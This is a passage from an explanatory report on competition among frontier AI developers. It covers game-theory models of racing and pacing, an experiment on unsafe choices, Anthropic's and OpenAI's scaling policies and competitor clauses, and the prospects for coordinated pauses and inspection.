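| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

A racing firm advances faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants to slow down. If only one firm races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, because it gains from its own faster progress without losing from its rival's. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

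Between those limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing together from level positions is worth 0.40 and racing together is worth 0.345. Suppose also that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes the race, it gets 0.340, which is less than the 0.345 it gets by racing from the start.

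Hassabis and Amodei described this situation, in which each would stop if the others did. Their statements don't prove that their companies are in it, because an executive whose company gains from racing whatever the others do might say the same thing.

With pacing, the leader also loses its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader slows or pauses while the follower always races until it is level. The leader accepts this because both firms then keep to the safe pace. Pacing is easier to begin early, because the leader prefers to race forever if safety research is too far behind. Waiting for the research to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth, during which the leader's existing technology would remain dangerous.

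Three changes make pacing easier to sustain and racing harder:

- Safety research advances faster. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a race then gains little over the safe pace.
- The technology becomes more dangerous, so a race costs more.
- The firms become more patient. A race gets more dangerous as it goes on, and patient firms give more weight to those later risks. If the hazard is constant, patience makes no difference.

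Faster safety research isn't always enough to prevent racing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The analysis so far counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

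### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm cannot respond to a rival's progress without seeing it, and companies often use models internally for months before selling them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing as well, but too late to remove that lead.

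In their formula, the temptation to cheat grows with the lag before the rival notices. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if the rival never notices. Cheating becomes worth as much as pacing at a lag of about 0.61 of the model's units of time, so the two firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than that. Above the upper limit on the hazard, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, and below the lower limit they can't sustain it at all.

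A company that builds a dangerous model and keeps it secret prevents customers from misusing it, but also gives rivals a reason to suspect that it is racing, so withholding a model is not entirely cautious. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by announcing Mythos Preview, though an announcement also gives rivals a hint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a less revealing method, in which an outside evaluator such as METR works inside each company and tracks its unreleased models.

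### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, examines how far two firms push a dangerous technology before they stop. In the model, both advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes from developing new technology, not from using what already exists, so it disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. A firm has reason to continue as long as the rate at which progress raises its profit exceeds the disaster hazard. In one example, progress raises profit at a rate of 0.3 without rivalry, and taking business from an equally advanced rival adds 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. The firms would stop at a hazard of 0.3 without rivalry, but with it they stop somewhere between about 0.43 and 0.8. They never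 go past 0.8, because at that point each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

The limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first keeps losing business to its rival, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too. If noticing takes too long on average, both firms may race until disaster is certain, even though both would have stopped if they could notice instantly. In an example with a 10% yearly discount rate and a hazard that makes a disaster 63% likely in each year of racing, "too long" means more than 15 years. When firms notice sooner, each still prefers to stop second, so they may race past the limit, but only briefly if they notice quickly enough.

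Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. If both think this is likely enough, stopping first isn't worth the risk, and in every equilibrium both firms race until disaster strikes. With more trust, the firms can agree to stop on the same day, but they may also race forever. With still more trust, a firm gains by stopping first unless it is fairly sure its rival will stop anyway, and endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely.

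Faster news can make this worse before it makes it better. In the same example, suppose each firm sees only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational. If a firm needs more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, the two can still stop on the same day, because waiting to check would take too long. If the delay is between 2.3 years and about seven months, each would rather wait and check, and both race to disaster. Only with a delay below seven months does it pay to stop first and count on a rational rival to follow. (Such slight trust is enough only because racing in this example is so deadly.)

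This also qualifies the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that, in their model, a race becomes more dangerous when firms know how capable their rivals are. Learning quickly that a rival has stopped usually makes the race safer, provided the firms trust each other enough to act on it.

How firms respond to danger depends largely on whether stopping ends it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that persists after both firms have stopped, as it might if dangerous models were already in use. A firm then weighs the profit from going further against only the additional risk, because stopping wouldn't remove the existing risk. If the existing risk is already severe, the firm has less future profit to protect, so a uniformly higher danger prolongs the race.

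### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons why companies race. He considers three equal laboratories as they advance from the bottom to the top of the capability scale in his follower equation. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Speed brings three benefits or temptations:

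- Impatience: a laboratory prefers profits sooner.
- The hazard externality: a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three, but each counts only its own loss.
- The contest: arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a large commercial prize.

Gan measures each by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard before a laboratory accepted it. With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a contest sensitivity κ, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of

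Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In his main case this is 8.3% a month, of which impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. If a common rule set the same pace for all three laboratories to maximise their joint profit, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. This is because one of them wins the prize at any common speed, so the industry as a whole gains nothing by hurrying to win it.

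| | Computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts the danger from its own research in full | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction to 6% under the common rule. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a laboratory that ignores most of the danger will take more risk for the same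 prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% and the externality for more.

These percentages aren't evidence about real companies. The 18 months and the 75% are the same example figures as in Gan's follower model. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and chose the contest sensitivity that would produce that result. The contest looks large because the other two motives, at the values he assumed, can't explain such a fast race. Still, the model shows that companies could race this hard without being especially impatient or misjudging the danger.

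Adding laboratories makes the race worse in this model. Two laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95%, with an 81% chance. Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computing power, so the result doesn't show what would happen if more laboratories shared a fixed supply of chips.

The laboratories also speed up when safety improves. If a rule made each of them spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow development.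 The accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

### Does easy copying weaken the motive to race?

If rivals can quickly copy whatever a company achieves, being first is worth less, which should make companies less eager to race. But copying also keeps rivals close behind, which gives the leader more reason to hurry.

Gan shows that copying completely removes the motive to race if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them always work from the same frontier. No laboratory can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because each laboratory's research speeds up everyone's arrival and everyone's danger in the same proportion. The laboratories then slow down to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it.

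In practice, copying is slower and less complete than in Gan's model. Gan points out that if findings spread with a lag, their discoverer has a temporary head start, which restores some of the incentive to race. Private research also gives each laboratory a reason to speed up. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. This last problem is serious for a leader worried about an unsafe release, because the sharing that reduces the incentive to race also gives the capability to anyone who wants to misuse it.

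Economists studied the same question in ordinary industries, where faster innovation is welcome. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), modelled pairs of firms in which a follower must draw level before it can take the lead. Firms that are level try hardest to innovate, because one step forward lets them escape the competition. A little imitation almost always speeds up innovation by bringing more firms level, but a lot slows it down because innovators soon lose whatever they gain.

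Gan's contest formula gives a rough estimate of how much a head start matters. With his contest sensitivity of 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize by about 1.08. If two laboratories are level, gaining a month raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points. If one is two years ahead, it has an 86% chance, and another month adds only about 0.9 points. The follower would gain about the same amount by closing the gap by a month.

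Suppose copying brings these two laboratories level. If nobody can copy their new work, the reward for gaining a month roughly doubles. If rivals copy half of each new month's advantage before it can affect who wins, the reward is about the same as it was with the two-year gap. If they copy more than half, both laboratories have less reason to race than they had with that gap. On these assumptions, copying old achievements intensifies the race, but copying new ones reduces the incentive to race.

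AI developers seem closer to the conditions that intensify racing, because followers can copy last year's achievements more easily than the leaders' newest methods. Leads on Epoch AI's index usually last only weeks, yet the companies still want to lead. Perhaps they expect a later lead to last longer and be worth far more.

For the same reason, it is hard to predict how better defences against copying would affect the race. They would make each advance more rewarding, but also widen the gap between leader and follower. In the two-team version of the Armstrong model, a wider gap improves safety because it lets the leader take more precautions. But the model holds the value of winning constant, so it leaves out the greater reward from each advance.

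### How people play a race

These models assume that companies calculate their advantage. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and based their main analysis on 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more points that round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent got 2.4 points, and the opponent got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they got 2 each, and if both chose Safe they got 1 each. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player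 ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

The more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings if they won or tied. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%. A person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, added later, differed from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One passage describes more Unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the main regressions show fewer.

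The clearest result is that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that a company races because its rival does.

The result in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses that did not separate rounds by previous choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this evidence was also weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

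The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster that AI developers fear, because an Unsafe player could ruin only her own winnings. And every player had exactly one rival, so the results can't show whether people would take fewer risks without competition.

### What the models leave out

Most of these results come from models of two identical firms. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop by a definite limit also works for a larger group, but only if every firm immediately sees each of the others stop. Gan allows any number of laboratories but assumes they are identical. Real rivals have different incentives. A company that publishes its model weights seeks a different prize from one that sells access, and a follower with few customers has less profit to lose in a disaster.

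Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out governments. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government can do things that a firm in the model can't, such as blocking a rival's access to chips, inspecting its own companies or paying them to go faster. It may also care more about not losing to an adversary than about profit, a motive closer to the enmity in the Armstrong model.

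Perhaps the most important thing these models leave out is disagreement about the danger. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms know how the hazard depends on capability, and so does Gan's. In the earlier example, only racing can last when the hazard is below 0.5. If the true hazard is 0.9, a firm that estimates it correctly would be willing to pace if its rival did. But a firm that estimates it at 0.4 thinks both would earn more by racing, so no promise from its rival would persuade it to slow down. As with the unilateralist's curse, the more firms there are, the more likely at least one is to make this mistake, and the others must then decide how to respond to a rival that doesn't share their fear.

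## Should a careful developer stop if its rivals will not?

A developer that fears its next model will be unsafe can stop alone, even if a rival doesn't share that fear. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### The argument for continuing

The case for carrying on has three premises and a conclusion:

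1. If a careful developer stops, others will reach the same capability anyway.
2. Those others will be less careful, and the least careful of them will set the pace.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable models and influence laws and industry practice. It loses much of this ability if it falls behind.
4. Therefore, stopping alone leaves the world less safe than continuing carefully.

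All three premises appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version of the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. In June 2026 it applied the same reasoning to a pause in development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company argued that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mostly give the lead to those that continued.

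OpenAI took a different position that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes it as saying that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. In practice this can have the same result, since a company that leaves the pace to governments may continue development until they act.

Good evidence supports the first premise. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and an open model with some of the same skills followed within about four months. But the word "anyway" doesn't specify when others will arrive. In the earlier 100-point example, the follower needed twice as long when the leader halted, so the leader's progress is part of the reason others arrive so soon.

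Whether the second premise holds depends on how a developer slows down and what it does with the time. In Gan's main calculation, a one-year halt spent on safety research greatly reduced the total risk of catastrophe, while some gentler slowdowns raised it.

Anthropic's best evidence for the third premise is that other companies copied its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic publishing its first one in September 2023, and that such policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had this influence while it was behind, since OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index until February 2024.

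In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how the company influenced its rivals through hiring (Amodei, 2026). He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits had done so, the other companies usually became much more interested in those practices. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Safety research doesn't require a permanent lead either, because a developer that stops training can still study its strongest model and falls behind only as rivals pass it.

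The argument also assumes that the developer stays careful while keeping up with its rivals. In the two-team race described earlier, the leader could take fewer precautions without falling behind as its lead shrank. A company that drops precautions to match a careless rival makes its own presence at the frontier less valuable.

### The pledge and its replacement

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a firm public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The company defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached a given capability, Anthropic had to put the matching safeguards in place, whatever its competitors were doing.

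The rule led Anthropic to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the third safety level, ASL-3, in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. But it had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping that governments would recognize the danger by the time it needed those levels.

Anthropic gives three reasons for abandoning this approach. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that newer models were out before the trials finished. Second, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, the highest levels might require security that no company can achieve alone, such as RAND's SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible".

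Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a procedure for cases where the company relies on the argument from replaceability, the claim that stopping achieves little because others would do the same thing. If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must write a report. In it, the company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.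 If the argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

### Waiting while ahead

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, kept all three.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
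|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
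| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise is the most similar to the old pledge, and it can't produce a long delay if rivals are close behind. If the nearest rival would need six months to catch up, and Anthropic considers a lead of less than two months insignificant, the promise holds for about four months, however dangerous the model is. If the rival is 47 days behind and equally well equipped, the promise might never apply.

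Anthropic could also face a close competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Neither promise to delay covers that case, because the first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead and the second only if its competitors are safe. Yet the argument for continuing is about this case, which is also where a race is most dangerous. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

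A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress or the company expects it to. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold each year, doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold, because two years' progress would fit into one. In July Anthropic made this test harder to pass by adding a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much.

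Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had passed the threshold. In the prospectus it filed on 10 November, before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before the filing, it had published a safety assessment concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold by itself.

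The first half of the "in the lead" condition may therefore hold, since it covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop. The second half, which requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, is much harder to satisfy. A week after the filing, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "High" for AI self-improvement, though on its own scale. The promise to delay probably doesn't bind Anthropic now.

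### OpenAI's clause and its Charter

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added its own competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework. The clause allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

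Outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI's main condition has been met, because a release is public. Anthropic's promise depends on what competitors will soon develop, which nobody outside those companies can see. But OpenAI's other conditions are weaker than they look. If the other developer's model refuses nothing, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's attack scenarios, almost any safeguard is more protective. Each company can also honestly judge that it adds little risk while the total keeps growing, as with the marginal risk of open models.

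The clause permits weaker safeguards without requiring them. OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, three months after Zhipu released GLM-5.3.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

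Under this promise, OpenAI would show more restraint if a rival was succeeding, while under the 2025 clause it would show less if a rival was reckless. If two companies both kept the Charter's promise, the one behind would stop, and the leader could slow down without losing its place. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and whether its values are acceptable, and a company that has raised billions to beat a competitor has strong reasons to find fault with that competitor's values.

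### Each company can cite the others

Critics object that the first premise is partly self-fulfilling. Each company continues because it expects the others to, and by continuing it gives them the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI can each cite the other as a reason to continue, and both can cite China.

Each developer can be right that its own withdrawal would achieve little, and the result can still be bad if they all continue. In the earlier ten-actor example, the withdrawal of any one actor barely lowered the chance of an unsafe release, but if all ten withdrew, the chance would be zero.

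Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic and helped write version 3.0, has answered this objection. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. He denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer joint restraint but races for fear of the others. If he is right, those companies wouldn't follow Anthropic's example, and its pledge wasn't restraining them.

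He also argues that a lone pause could make regulation less likely. He expects that, in the current political climate, Anthropic would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He thinks a proposal to end the race without a winner is more believable when it comes from a company that is winning.

This reply is persuasive about companies that see little danger, because no promise slows them in any of the models in the previous section. It is weaker for companies that do see danger. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January that they would prefer a joint pause, and a company that announces it will continue regardless makes such a pause less believable. Karnofsky doesn't name the companies he has in mind, so outsiders can't check how many of Anthropic's main rivals belong to each group.

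### What can a rival rely on?

A promise to slow down is useful to a rival if the rival can secure it by slowing down too. Anthropic's promise to delay depends instead on Anthropic being in the lead. Anthropic waits if a rival holds back and leaves it ahead, but is free to proceed if the rival speeds up and removes the lead. The promise therefore gives a rival that wants to slow the race no assurance that Anthropic will stay slow once the two are level.

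The second promise comes closer because it depends on competitors' safety. But it applies only after all of them have shown that they have contained the risk, so it can't help two companies that are both still unsafe and want to slow down together.

Karnofsky agrees that these promises are limited, and regards them as a way to signal intentions, not as a solution to the coordination problem. Anthropic often can't know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or what models they use internally, so a stricter promise might force it to make a sacrifice that helped nobody.

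The change also affects how much others will trust future promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old pledge when making important decisions, and that breaking it made later coordination harder, both between laboratories and with governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. But because the company can rewrite the policy at any time, he calls the new version a plan of action that ultimately rests on trust.

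Karnofsky answers that the mistake was making the commitment, and he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of one. He says that escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning and that he never saw a voluntary pause as its main purpose. Some critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy required the company to stop. They argue that if Anthropic meant to use an escape clause, it should have included one in the text.

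His argument about honesty is better. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, while it built defences against the most capable states, so employees had a reason to conclude that no model had crossed it. The November filing fits his account, because Anthropic declared the threshold met when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. Investors' legal rights may explain some of that candour, though, since a false statement in a prospectus can be costly. Anthropic also gave up a rule that might have made it stop, and the finding led instead to a disclosure to shareholders.

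### Who decides what counts as a lead?

The policy doesn't define a "significant lead". Anthropic decides whether it has one, and it earns more if its decision lets it continue development. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so its judgment about whether it has a clear lead can now affect its share price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, fears the listing will increase the pressure to stay ahead of competitors. That pressure could push the judgment in either direction, because companies like to tell investors they are far ahead, but under this policy a clear lead would oblige Anthropic to wait.

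Approval by the trust and reviews by outside experts provide some protection. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't order the company to stop.

### Replaceable but still taking part

Even if all the premises were true, some people would reject the conclusion. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and the weapons will arrive sooner. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept, but Williams argued that this leaves out the important fact that George would be the one doing the work.

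Jacob Coxon, a researcher, made a choice similar to George's refusal when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the industry's approach to safety. In November, he told reporters outside the company's offices that "the companies are the problem", according to IBTimes UK, and called for a ban on AI that improves itself without human oversight. His departure probably didn't slow Anthropic much, but on this view that doesn't settle whether he should have stayed.

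Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that consequences matter but disputes how they are weighed. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards very powerful AI to spread good practices, which encourages others both to race and to copy those practices. This is a bad trade if the practices are still far from adequate, as he believes they are.

Anthropic doesn't claim that replaceability justifies continuing in every case. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, even for reasons other than its consequences. He has described some of those circumstances in a private document, which he may later adapt for publication. The document may guide Anthropic, but competitors can't respond to its conditions while it stays private. Karnofsky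 opposes committing to a pause in advance because he doubts he could define the right circumstances precisely enough.

A developer that continues because its rivals will not stop should keep checking that this is still true. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, but the project continued.

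### What pausing alone has cost

Anthropic's record in 2026 offers some evidence on whether a company can slow down by itself and stay competitive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest claim that a developer lost its position through restraint, though it comes from the developer itself. Anthropic still released new flagship models in November, and its share sale that month raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. Nobody knows how much stronger the company would have been without the delay.

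UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection against theft of the weights and more confidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

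The six-week delay is almost as long as the 47 days that separated Claude Fable 5 from the OpenAI model it nearly matched, so Anthropic could lose a place in the rankings. The loss would not be visible until the new model came out. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay didn't worry investors.

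Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule. The prospectus filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which is probably true because a false claim would risk a lawsuit. But the prospectus doesn't show whether the work would otherwise have started on time.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The two periods give a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can sustain alone and how much it considers necessary.

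OpenAI had a similar experience. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, released a stronger model within weeks of Astra's planned release date, and did not visibly lose its position among competitors.

A company can therefore pause alone for weeks, and probably for a few months if it has a good lead and other products to sell. These delays are weak evidence of whether a company could sustain the much longer stop that the old pledge might have required. Anthropic may face a harder test in January, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's security still isn't good enough.

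## What would it take for rivals to hold back together?

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a model by weeks in 2026, but a developer that wanted to stop for a year or more without losing its place would need its rivals to stop too. Companies or governments could arrange this through coordinated restraint, in which each holds back as long as the others do.

Such an agreement must meet three conditions:

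- It covers everyone who could reach the dangerous capability before it ends.
- The parties can see cheating early enough to respond.
- Each party prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it.

Rivals have held back together before. *Agreements Have a Clock* points to the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on strategic weapons, and to the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both relied on terms that the parties could check.

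### Who has to take part

Suppose a three-year pact bans work on the $1 billion capability from the earlier example. If training costs fall threefold a year, a developer with $37 million could afford it by the end of the pact. If they fall sixfold a year, $4.6 million would be enough. By then, the pact would have to cover many ordinary companies as well as the few rich ones it began with.

This somewhat overstates the problem. Many of the savings would come from the companies that sign, so costs would probably fall more slowly while the pact lasted. The parties could also agree to keep new training methods secret.

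Open models further enlarge the group that would have to hold back, because anyone can download one and build on it. No agreement can recall the copies, so a pact can only hold back capabilities that nobody has published yet. The pact also has to include the developers who publish the strongest open models. In late 2026 these are mostly Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot, so a pact among only American companies would leave out the most likely source of an unsafe release.

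### What inspectors can see

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, usually in big data centres that use a lot of electricity, so it is much easier to watch than most AI research. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, relies on this. As *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities.

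Rivals who monitored each other by counting chips would miss a lot of copying. A developer that distills the leader's model buys answers generated on the leader's chips, so it needs fewer chips of its own. Someone adapting an open model needs fewer still. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 uses at least 64 chips, which would fit in a few cabinets.

Small-scale research is also hard to detect. A team could test a more efficient training method on small models, and a good result would reduce the number of chips needed for a secret training run later. Even in an audited data centre, inspectors might struggle to tell reinforcement learning from ordinary customer use, because both consist largely of a model generating text.

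Checking such work requires records of what the chips are doing, or people inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, who would work for an outside organisation but have employee-like access. They would check a company's training processes as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

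Inspection can also give away secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. This is a particular problem for AI, where an important training secret may be only a sentence or two long. Plan A would make research transparent, which would help inspectors check that the leader was keeping its word but would also help the follower catch up.

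### Gan's agreement game

Gan tries to estimate how long an agreement between two countries could last. The leading country is six months ahead, and both consider stopping capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. In his scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month joint pause lowers this to 27%, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone and does safety research.

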